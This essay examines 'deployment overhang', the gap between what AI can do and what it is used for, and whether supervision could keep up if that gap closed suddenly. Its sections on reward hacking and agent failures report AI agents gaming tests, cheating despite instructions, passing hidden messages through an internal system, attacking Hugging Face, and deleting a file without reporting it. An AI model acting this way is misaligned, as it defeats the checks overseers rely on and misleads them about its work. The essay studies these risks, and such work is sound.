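# Deployment overhang: the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for, and the risk that it closes suddenly

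## What deployment overhang means

Deployment overhang is the gap between the work and autonomy that existing AI systems can handle and what people and organisations give them. An overhang exists when a system does a job well in tests but its owner still does not let it do that job.

Medical diagnosis is a clear example. Microsoft has built a system called MAI-DxO that works through a patient's case by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* says that, "in research settings", it beats the physicians the company tested it against on some of medicine's hardest cases. When Microsoft published its first results in 2025, with a headline accuracy of 85.5 per cent, it said the system needed more validation and was not ready for clinical use, as TechRepublic reported in *Microsoft’s Medical AI Redefines Diagnostics*. Fortune (2025) quoted Microsoft's team as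 wanting "evidence drawn from real clinical environments" first. The comparison favoured the system because the doctors could not consult textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. The test cases were also all rare and complex, so the results don't show how the system would do on everyday ones.

Delays of this sort are ordinary in health care. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, reports that diagnostic systems which match human accuracy in research often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, clinical integration and physician training before widespread use. Some of this delay presumably makes the systems safer to use, so a gap between ability and use is not in itself a mistake. Claims about what AI can do also deserve some suspicion. A high score on benchmark cases is evidence of how a system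 will perform with real patients, but it is weaker evidence than a trial on a ward, and any estimate of the overhang has the same weakness.

### Three parts of the gap

Part of the gap exists because many people do not use AI at all. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems in early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 per cent. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60 per cent of the world's workers, often lack the expertise, computing infrastructure or money to adopt AI.

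Another part of the overhang consists of users who give AI only simple tasks. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) found that among active users of the paid business version of ChatGPT, 19 per cent had never used its data analysis tool and 14 per cent had never used its reasoning mode, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These users already had access to both, since their employers had paid for it. OpenAI describes the missing step as moving from asking questions to delegating work.

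The remaining part is autonomy. A user can hand over a hard task and still allow the system almost no freedom in doing it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "autonomy" for the degree to which a system operates independently of human direction and oversight, and treats it as the joint product of the model's behaviour, the user's habits and the software's design. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by default asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn that off. Two programmers can therefore give the same model the same task, with one approving each command and the other leaving it to work unattended.

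A single figure for "AI use" hides these differences, which matter for supervision. Someone who starts asking a chatbot for recipes adds activity that hardly needs supervising. A firm that stops approving each of its software's actions may add no users or tasks, but it removes a check from every step. The obstacles also differ in how quickly they can be removed. A firm can change a permission setting in seconds, while bringing AI to a region with poor internet connections takes years.

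### Where the word comes from, and what it is easily confused with

In discussions of AI, "overhang" first referred to computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines that term as a situation in which there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems when someone writes the software for them. In that situation, as soon as one such system exists, many probably do.

Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, used the idea to argue that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement of AI by AI, would be much more sudden after a late breakthrough than after an early one. If hardware is the limiting factor, the first human-level AI will run on about the largest machine its builders can afford. There will be little spare computing power for more copies, and further growth will be only as fast as hardware improves. If software is the limiting factor,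 hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing insight, so when they find it, there will already be enough machines to run many copies.

Compute overhang, the more common name today, has since been used more loosely. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to new algorithms that suddenly exploit existing computing power far better than the old ones did. *Taboo “compute overhang”* separates several meanings, one of which is the room left to improve on the first artificial general intelligence by using better algorithms with the same amount of training compute. Deployment overhang differs from all of these because it concerns a jump in what people use AI for, with the abilities already in place, rather than a jump in what AI can do.

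In both ideas, one input accumulates while another limits progress, and removing that limit produces a jump. In the deployment version, AI capability has accumulated and adoption is the bottleneck. The analogy is imperfect because Sandberg's bottleneck was a missing insight, which could be applied on every computer at once after someone found it. Adoption consists of millions of separate decisions by hospitals, banks and programmers who have different reasons for holding back. Anyone who expects the gap to close suddenly has to name something that would change a great many of those decisions together.

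Deployment overhang also differs from abilities that nobody has yet drawn out of a model, because people can't decline to use an ability they don't know about. Jack Clark used "capability overhang" for these undiscovered abilities in March 2023, the month OpenAI announced its model GPT-4. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that users would discover it together over the coming years. A reader commenting on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* calls this "elicitation overhang", where elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. The reader suggests that, with a decent amount of effort, people might get much more help with biological weapons out of existing models than those models seem to offer.

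Unused abilities are harder to distinguish from undiscovered ones when new software is involved. *The Agency Overhang*, a post from the months after GPT-4's release, described models that were very good at short mental tasks but poor at carrying out plans with many steps. Better software around the model, or better training, might add the missing planning ability within weeks or months. This would uncover a new ability and create a reason to use it at the same time.

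By 2026 the AI industry was using "capability overhang" to mean that AI was underused, but the term had no settled definition. OpenAI published three definitions over four days that January. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defined it as the gap between what the tools can do and the value that people, businesses and countries capture. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), the head of OpenAI's programme for governments, defined it as the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These gaps can change independently. A company might hand an enormous amount of work to AI and get little value from it. The overhang measured by value would then stay wide, even though the amount of AI activity that needs supervision had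 soared. Activity is therefore the better measure for questions of supervision.

The phrase has spread beyond OpenAI. The Global Governance Institute's *The Capability Overhang* (2026) applies it to businesses, schools and regulators that lag behind the models. Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality* quotes the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, who told developers in June that today's models are "more capable than the things we're using them for".

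The term "deployment overhang" comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study, which found that the company's models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice. The study used the term only for autonomy. The wider sense also applies this contrast between ability and practice to non-users and simple tasks.

### Agents and their supervision

Much of the concern about a sudden change in use is about agents. Anthropic defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines the term more narrowly, as a system that plans, works through multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". Anthropic's definition suits this subject better because it leaves open how much oversight agents get.

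A model alone only produces output. An agent framework, also called scaffolding or a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to keep working. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, which chains many calls to GPT-4 and gives the model access to tools. Frameworks matter to the overhang because a developer can release a new one for a model that has been on the market for months, and use can then rise without any advance in the model.

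Adoption is one user's or one firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the technology's spread through society. The speed of both varies widely by field. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI coding assistants reached most areas of software development within one to four years of release. A hospital system can take about as long to get from good research results to the clinic.

Monitoring means having people or software watch deployed systems while they run to notice harm. It differs from keeping a "human in the loop", where a person reviews and approves actions before the system carries them out. Approval takes more labour with every action an agent takes, while a monitor who steps in only when something looks wrong can cover many more actions but will miss some harmful ones. Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, but doesn't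 require approving every action. That is plausible for coding, where a programmer can test the result before releasing it, but less obviously right for a payment or a prescription.

Incident response means detecting a harmful event, containing it, repairing the damage and reporting it. Agents make this harder. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that an incident with an older kind of AI system may come down to one input and one output, while an agent's incident unfolds over a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory accesses and contacts with other systems. An agent that deletes the wrong records at step forty may have misread a file at step three. Somebody has to reconstruct the steps in between and perhaps undo changes made at several of them.

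Oversight capacity is the amount of AI activity that people and their tools can monitor, check, stop and correct in a given time. This capacity is limited, and the related field of testing models before release is already under strain. Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that the pace of development and sharply rising computing costs were putting pressure on the researchers who do this testing.

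### The question

Whether deployment overhang is dangerous depends on two things. Can the gap close suddenly? And would oversight capacity fall behind if it did?

The overhang closes suddenly if AI use grows so fast that the capacity to supervise it can't keep up, however many months that takes. Suppose a company's agents perform 1,000 actions a day that should be checked, and its reviewers, with their software, can check exactly 1,000. If the actions double every three months and checking capacity doubles every year, then after a year the agents perform 16,000 such actions a day and the reviewers can check 2,000, leaving seven in eight unchecked. If checking capacity had grown as fast as the actions, the reviewers could have checked all 16,000.

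Because models keep improving, AI use could multiply many times over while the gap between what models can do and what they are used for stays as wide as before. The existing overhang matters because it leaves room for use to grow without a new model.

Estimating the speed of adoption and the growth of oversight also takes different evidence. Adoption depends on prices, software, competition, law and trust. Oversight depends on hiring, tools, access to records and, increasingly, how much of the work AI can safely do. There are fewer numbers on oversight. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the research group EleutherAI, tries to model what it calls the "oversight race". It cites related work, such as Paul Christiano's argument that our ability to measure whether we are getting what we want will erode as AI grows more complex, but reports no earlier quantitative treatment of the race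 itself.

Experts disagree about how quickly deployment will happen. Bengio and colleagues report that some expect it to accelerate once organisations see concrete gains, while others think organisations and regulators need years to adapt whatever the technology does. Rules written for rapid deployment may therefore come too early, and rules that assume slow adoption may prove too weak.

There are four competing views of the gap. The first is that it is a risk, because existing abilities could come into wide and autonomous use before anyone is ready to supervise them. OpenAI instead sees the gap as lost benefits, which countries and companies should recover by adopting AI faster and using it more deeply. The third view is that capabilities should grow more slowly so that safeguards can catch up. *The Agency Overhang* argues for doing this by pausing large training runs, and warns against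 rushing to build agents to use up the overhang. The fourth view is that adoption is too slow for the gap to close suddenly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor represent this view, and reject "fast takeoff" scenarios in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

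## The view that the gap is a stored risk

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early version of this view in 2023, when companies were spending billions of dollars on training larger language models. He considered what would happen if they spent only millions on agents built from those models. If agents were weak mainly because few people had tried to improve them, the easy improvements would remain to be made. He called this neglected work "dry tinder". Better models would make building agents more rewarding, investment would increase, and developers would make all the easy improvements within a short time.

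Early work on agents therefore slows later progress, because it uses up improvements that developers would otherwise make in the rush. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day in 2023, by improving agents, would give back about half a day later. He valued a later day at roughly twice a day in 2023, because researchers could by then study failures in systems close to the dangerous ones, more people would be working on the problem, and governments tend to respond to what AI can already do. Losing one day in 2023 to gain half a day later therefore roughly breaks even.

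The net gain from one day of speed-up is g × v − 1, where g is the give-back in days and v is the value of a later day relative to an early one. Christiano was sympathetic to estimates of g from 0 to 0.9. If v is 2, a give-back of 0 loses the whole day, and a give-back of 0.9 gains the equivalent of 0.8 of an early day. The break-even point is g = 1/v, so someone who values a later day at four early ones needs a give-back of only 0.25 to break even. Both inputs are guesses, and Christiano presented them that way.

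The give-back is larger in areas of AI that developers have neglected. If developers sped up every part of AI by a day, powerful AI would arrive a day earlier and nobody would get any time back. Christiano reasoned that the average give-back across all kinds of progress must therefore be zero, with neglected areas above the average and well-funded ones below it. Agent software is no longer neglected. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists Codex, AntiGravity and Claude Code among the leading companies' many recent products for automating software engineering, and cites a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of developers used AI tools daily. Speeding up agent software by a day therefore probably gives back less time now than it did in 2023.

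Christiano was writing about investment in agents, but his argument partly applies to the deployment overhang, which is about adoption. Each job that employers hand to AI early leaves one fewer to hand over in a later rush. But better models keep adding jobs that employers could hand over, which widens the gap again. Adoption also earns revenue that AI companies can spend on stronger models. Christiano saw the same drawback in better agents, which would attract investment and leave less time to react.

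For these reasons he did not recommend deliberately speeding up agents for the sake of safety. He was hesitant about the idea, thought it would achieve little for the effort, and said he would strongly discourage others from trying. He wanted only to defend publishing tests of what agents can do, even if developers learned something from the results. If existing models could already transform the economy with the right agent software, he thought the priority would be to notice that overhang and slow the training of stronger models.

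### The hope about reward hacking

Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. Agents in 2023 worked towards a goal in small steps that people could read, and the language model chose each step by predicting what a person would approve of. Nobody had to train it to maximise a measurable score. He therefore hoped agents might become as useful as people before serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is checked, instead of doing the work.

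Critics replied at the time that developers would not keep building agents that way. They expected more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises whole tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. They were largely right. Gui (2026) describes in *Coding or Cheating?* how developers now train leading coding agents on real software projects and reward them when the tests pass. When Gui gave such models hard problems they had not seen before, in an environment where the answer could not leak, nearly every one tried to find the answer instead of working it out. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the file system for hidden tests.

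The evaluation team whose results Christiano wanted published later became METR, and it supplied some of the first clear evidence against his hope. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of OpenAI's model o3. The model reward-hacked in 0.7 per cent of runs on a broad suite of software tasks, but in every run of one particular task on a harder suite, where it could see the scoring code. METR then asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans matched what the user wanted. It answered "no" ten times out of ten, so misunderstanding the request does not explain the cheating. Instructions not to cheat helped little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a table of METR's results in which o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs, both under the original prompt and after the line "Please do not cheat". Each figure comes from only 20 runs,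 and METR described the behaviour as relatively benign because it was so easy to spot.

Training method seems to matter, as the critics expected. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, compares two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on identical tasks. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the model with extra reinforcement learning cheated at a rate of 13.9 per cent, against 0.6 per cent for the other. The survey calls this suggestive evidence from one model family and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

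Splitting work between several agents, which Christiano expected to make a system easier to understand, can also spread cheating among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that shared a record of their work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, a third cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

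Readable steps also give no protection if nobody reads them. Rogero recounts that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, at first to pass each other messages. OpenAI noticed only when the activity caused a crash in early July. The company patched the flaws and continued the training. Later that month, its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

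More recent results are better for some models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks, and gives a rate of 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from the same tracker of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence intervals are wide. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

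Serious reward hacking did arrive, and developers have since reduced it in their best models but not eliminated it. On the stored-risk view, the volume of use matters as much as the rate of cheating. If developers halve that rate while use grows fivefold, the number of cheats still rises to two and a half times what it was.

The tinder argument is about timing, so it would hold even if agents never cheated. But their tendency to cheat does undercut Christiano's separate reason for being relaxed about faster progress in agents. A rush to deploy agents would now mean using systems with a known tendency to game the checks on their work, and supervisors rely partly on those checks.

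### Skipping the weaker models

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave a different reason to expect a jump. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that much of AI's progress comes from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious limits on what a model can do, such as having no long-term memory or being unable to use a computer. He expected unhobbling to turn the chatbot into a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its messages, uses its software and completes projects that take weeks.

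He argues in a single paragraph that the models that come before the drop-in worker need a great deal of tedious work before they are useful, because firms have to change how they operate and build software to connect the model to everything else. The drop-in worker needs much less of this, since it fits into the arrangements firms already have for human staff. If the tedious work takes longer than the unhobbling, the drop-in worker will arrive before firms have made full use of the weaker models. In that case, he writes, "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous". He compares the effect to a sonic boom.

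Suppose a firm needs 18 months to fit today's model into its work, but a better model will come out in 12 months and take only three months to fit in. It makes sense for the firm to wait, because it would have the better system working in month 15, three months before it could finish fitting in today's model. The firm's use of AI therefore stays close to zero for over a year and then rises quickly. Even if today's model took only nine months to fit in, the firm would get just six months of use from it before the replacement was ready, which might not repay the cost.

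When the product appears, firms that have all been waiting for that kind of product will adopt it at about the same time, which is one way many separate decisions could change together. They will also have missed the chance to learn to supervise weaker agents on smaller jobs. This last point is an inference from Aschenbrenner's argument, as his paragraph is about commercial value and doesn't discuss supervision.

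He also hedged it more than its vivid name suggests. In the web version of the chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he writes that he expects the effect, but in the PDF edition he writes only that it "might" occur. In both, he says the error bars on his wider forecast are large and allows that regulation or social choices could easily slow the rollout in professions such as medicine and law.

The weakest point in Aschenbrenner's argument is the assumption that work on today's models is wasted when better ones arrive. A company that has connected its records to an AI system, set permissions and trained its staff can often put a newer model into the same system. The more of this work carries over, the less reason firms have to wait, and the more gradually use will rise. Even an agent that is easy to install needs accounts, access rights and someone responsible for its mistakes. The argument is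 therefore strongest for remote office work, where a new employee needs little more than a laptop and a login, and weaker for hospitals and factories.

### An illustration with numbers

Christiano and Aschenbrenner both give reasons why AI use might jump. Whether supervision would keep up is a separate question. Chan and colleagues, writing about the automation of AI research, define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved, and propose ways to measure both. The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the speed of adoption affects such a gap.

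Suppose existing AI systems could do 100 units of work that needs supervision, and people currently give them 20. Let D be the number of units in use and S the number supervisors can handle. S starts at 25 and grows by 15 a year. When D is larger than S, the difference is the exposure, the amount of AI work that nobody is properly supervising. In every case below, D rises steadily from 20 to 100 and then stays there, and the cases differ only in how long the rise takes.

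If the rise takes five years, D grows by 16 units a year and S by 15. S starts five units above D, and the difference shrinks by one unit a year until both reach 100 at the end of year five, so exposure stays at zero throughout.

If the rise takes one year, D grows by 80 units a year and passes S after about four weeks. At the end of the year D is 100 and S is 40, so exposure peaks at 60. Supervision then takes another four years to catch up, at 15 units a year. Total exposure is about 148 unit-years, where one unit-year is one unit of work that goes unsupervised for a year. Of this, 28 unit-years build up during the surge and 120 in the four years after it.

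| Years for use to rise from 20 to 100 | Peak exposure (units) | Total exposure by year five (unit-years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 69 |
| 2 | 45 | 108 |
| 1 | 60 | 148 |

All five cases start and end with the same amount of AI in use. Each year taken off the rise adds 15 units to the peak, which is the amount supervision would have grown by in that year. In its simplest form, the stored-risk view is that the danger comes from the years of preparation that a fast rise leaves out.

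The result also depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose better models raise the amount of work AI can do from 100 units to 180 before the surge begins, while people still use it for only 20. If use then rises to 180 in one year, peak exposure is 140, and supervision growing at 15 units a year would need more than nine years to catch up.

### If supervision responds

One objection is that supervision would grow faster in a crisis. Firms that see agents making expensive mistakes will hire reviewers, buy monitoring software and take away permissions. The wider claim that institutions adapt as use grows is central to the view that adoption is too slow for the gap to close suddenly. Its effect can be tested here with one change.

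Suppose that, from the end of year one, supervision (S) grows by an extra unit a year for every unit of exposure. Exposure is then 60, so S grows at first by 75 units a year instead of 15. The extra growth fades as exposure shrinks. After t further years, exposure is 75e^(−t) − 15, which reaches zero at t = ln 5, or about 1.6 years, compared with four years without the extra growth. Total exposure falls from 148 unit-years to about 64.

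That is a large improvement, but the peak is still 60, because the response starts only when the surge is over. If supervisors respond from the first day they fall behind, the peak drops to about 39 and the total to about 41 unit-years. That still leaves more than a third of the AI work unsupervised at the peak. An immediate response five times as strong would hold the peak to about 13. The objection therefore succeeds if supervision can expand very quickly and without delay. If firms first have to notice the problem, find a budget and train people, most of the peak remains.

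The objection also counts against the view that the gap can safely be left open. Suppose use stays at 20 units for three more years and then rises to 100 within one. If supervision grows by 15 units a year regardless, it reaches 70 before the surge. Unsupervised use then peaks at only 15 units and totals about nine unit-years, so the delay has removed most of the danger. But if supervision grows only when use does, it is still at 25 after the three years. Even if it then grows by 15 units a year, unsupervised use peaks at 60 units, the same as if the surge had happened today.

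The stored-risk view depends on the second assumption, or something close to it, because an unused ability is a growing danger only if the capacity to supervise it doesn't grow in the meantime. Each assumption is probably true of some things. Researchers can build general monitoring tools without waiting for every firm to adopt agents. But a bank that has never used agents has no records of how they fail on its own systems and no staff who have practised stopping them.

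### What the illustration leaves out

This comparison treats all work as equally risky. Forty units of supervision might cover every payment and prescription, and a peak of 60 would then do little harm because only meeting notes and first drafts would go unchecked. Or the unsupervised part might include the most dangerous work, if that is also the hardest to check. How supervisors choose what to check could matter as much as how many supervisors there are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which similarly compares AI's capabilities with the capacity to control them, cautions that a widening gap does not by itself show that catastrophe will follow.

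It also treats exposure as ending cleanly, but some harm can't be undone. Faisal describes one of Gray Swan's scenarios, in which an agent was assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A reviewer who arrives 18 months later can prevent the next deletion but can't bring back a file that has no copy. Where harm is permanent, the first weeks of a surge deserve much more weight than the total in unit-years gives them.

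Failures may also spread between units, whereas the illustration counts 60 unsupervised units as 60 independent problems. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading, as 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. If agents that work together pick up each other's shortcuts, harm could grow faster than exposure does.

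D and S are also not independent, although the illustration assumes they are. Chan and colleagues describe how automating AI research can increase oversight by freeing researchers to spend more time on it, producing detailed logs for them to check, and speeding up the development of automated monitoring. Automation can also lead companies to employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the close knowledge of the code that they need to find errors. If a firm lost ten units of supervision in this way during the one-year surge, the peak would be 70 instead of 60, and the recovery would take eight months longer. Chan and colleagues add that organisations may not use all their oversight capacity, because it costs money or because they are careless. The illustration assumes they use all of it.

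The illustration's largest omission may be that firms decide how much AI to use, since it raises D to 100 whatever the risk. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models what a firm would choose if more capable AI came with more authority over its systems, so that a security breach would do more damage. When potential losses are high and the firm's controls are immature, a better model can lead it to deploy less AI, even after it has adjusted its spending on security. Banks and hospitals might then hold back from a surge without any regulator telling them to. But a firm holds back only for losses it expects to bear itself, so it has less reason to wait until its supervisors are ready if the harm from a mistake falls on its customers or other companies.

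## Two remedies: faster adoption or slower capability growth

The gap between what AI can do and what people use it for can narrow if people use AI more, or if developers improve it more slowly so that use has time to catch up. OpenAI has argued most prominently for wider use, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for slower improvement. But *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replying to Amodei: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." The frontier means the most capable models. OpenAI was by then eight months into a campaign for countries to use AI more. The two positions are consistent, since a government can train teachers to use today's models while limiting how fast stronger ones arrive.

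### The case for faster adoption

In January 2026, OpenAI argued that steam engines and semiconductors brought their biggest gains when people put them to everyday use on a large scale. It said that AI is improving faster than people are adopting it, so countries are missing out on growth they could already have. OpenAI distinguishes access to the tools, which is all that handing out accounts provides, from "agency", by which it means the ability and incentive to use them in real work.

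The evidence on growth is weaker than the historical analogy. In a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, those who used ChatGPT's more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit AI would probably use those features more and save more time anyway. The workers also estimated the savings themselves, and may have left out the time colleagues later spent fixing mistakes.

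One of OpenAI's examples shows what well-supervised adoption can look like. Fleurique Franke, a Dutch general practitioner whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients, built customised versions of ChatGPT that draft replies to patients based on national guidelines. She reviews and personalises the drafts, and saves an estimated third of her time. She can send replies only as fast as she can read them, so her use of AI can't grow faster than her supervision of it.

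OpenAI's second concern is inequality between countries. It warns that the gap will not disappear on its own and may widen as some countries pull ahead in applying AI. Its own data only partly show rich countries ahead of poor ones. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, those in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used the models' reasoning most heavily on average, ahead of many wealthier countries. OpenAI cautions that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen users, because 20 dollars a month is a larger share of income there. The data are therefore a poor guide to how far whole populations have fallen behind.

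The company's remedy is a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which had partnerships with 11 governments by January 2026. Estonia has put a version of ChatGPT into every secondary school, and more than 60 per cent of its teachers use it weekly. In Australia, OpenAI is working with large employers and banks to train more than 1.5 million workers. OpenAI has also added help with health, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-ups to the programme. Some partnerships, such as those in Norway and the United Arab Emirates, also involve building data centres.

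Selling companies a tool may not be enough to change how they work. In May 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson wrote that OpenAI was forming a company to deploy AI and that other laboratories would soon do the same. He took this as evidence that AI's impact will need "top-down implementation". If he is right, adoption will depend on managers reorganising work. That is slower than employees starting to use a chatbot, but it hands much more work to AI at once.

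Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues for adoption with less reliance on national statistics. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) says that the abilities of existing models "are barely being used" and that the best models can reliably do weeks of human work with proper guidance. He asked one model to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D. It found no floor plan, so it worked from videos, photographs and two catalogues, placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots, and marked each book as certain, a guess or unknown. Another model made him an animated film trailer in 45 minutes.

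A mistake in these projects would have done almost no harm, and the "weeks" are Mollick's own estimate. The projects still show how easily a model's autonomy grows. Mollick gave some minor creative feedback for the second version of the trailer, but he made no production decisions and didn't know exactly how the model was doing the work. That is harmless in a film trailer, but in a bank's accounts it would be the kind of use that grows faster than people can supervise it.

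Mollick advises people to bring their own strengths to AI, including deep knowledge of a field. An experienced accountant, for example, can glance at a spreadsheet and sense that something is wrong. The knowledge that helps experts get better work out of a model also lets them catch its errors. Training them therefore adds some oversight as AI use grows, which a programme doesn't do if it spreads the tools to people who can't judge the results.

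### Does early use make later use safer?

OpenAI's safety argument for deployment is older than its economic one. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition to very powerful AI would be better than a sudden one. Releasing successively stronger systems would give people and governments time to understand them, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *How We Think About Safety and Alignment* (2025) adds the premise that AI progress is continuous. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

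The argument addresses the worry that supervision grows only when use does. It is better for a bank to make its first mistakes with an agent that can misfile a document than with one that can move money.

Only some of this learning carries over to the next model. A company that has worked out how to cut off an agent's access, restore deleted files and decide who answers for a mistake can use all of that with any later model. Knowledge of one model's faults goes out of date much faster. Staff who have learned that an agent invents invoice numbers may stop checking once a new version no longer does it, and miss whatever errors it makes instead. New models can also have abilities that their users don't know about. Mollick didn't know that the model he was using could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so.

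Amodei (2026) gives a blunter reason for doubt in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment, meaning whether they pursue what their developers intend, to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight. If he is right, developers learned fairly little about the most serious dangers from years of deploying weak systems, and the lessons come mainly from systems already close to the dangerous ones. Society may have learned more in those years than alignment researchers did, for example about cheating in schools or about fraud.

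Customers also can't learn what happens inside an AI company by using its products. OpenAI had been releasing products for years when its agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

The size of each step also matters. The argument supports giving weak systems to many people early, or giving strong systems small jobs first. It gives much less support to a campaign to move users quickly from asking questions to delegating whole projects, because that skips the intermediate stages in which they would learn. OpenAI's economic case and its safety case therefore both support adoption, but at different speeds.

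A company that sells usage also has a reason to understate the cost of supervision. OpenAI estimates depth of use by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working towards an answer. Business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models pay for those tokens. By this measure, the overhang shrinks whenever customers use more tokens, whether or not anyone checks the output. If a customer keeps a task away from AI because it would need two human reviewers, that task counts as part of the overhang.

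The incentive doesn't make the argument wrong, and OpenAI would lose customers after a public disaster. Altman also said in 2023 that the company would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. But OpenAI itself would decide whether that had happened. A fairer test of an adoption programme would report the errors it caused and the hours people spent checking the AI's work, as well as the time it saved.

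### The case for slower capability growth

In January 2026, Amodei still considered slowing or stopping AI fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). Anthropic and OpenAI still differed in June. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing development, while OpenAI insisted that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules.

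By September Amodei was calling outright for companies to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, which persuaded him that a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

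His plan has three steps. First, AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Puel notes that no laboratory had previously made such a unilateral commitment, but calls the measures modest.

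In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports pacing frontier AI development but calls a halt or pause both infeasible and undesirable. He proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier itself.

He is mainly concerned with alignment and misuse. Adoption is a secondary concern, which he addresses by saying that society must have a say in how people use AI and that more time for public deliberation would be good. His five principles are duties for developers, which limits what his proposal can do about the deployment overhang. A customer could still hand over ten times as much work to a model already on sale. If the stored-risk view is right about existing models, slowing the development of new ones stops the gap from growing but does not stop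 the present gap from closing suddenly.

### How much time pacing buys

Anthropic has started with small delays. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment. Dario Amodei, the company's CEO, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days before using it in research on stronger models.

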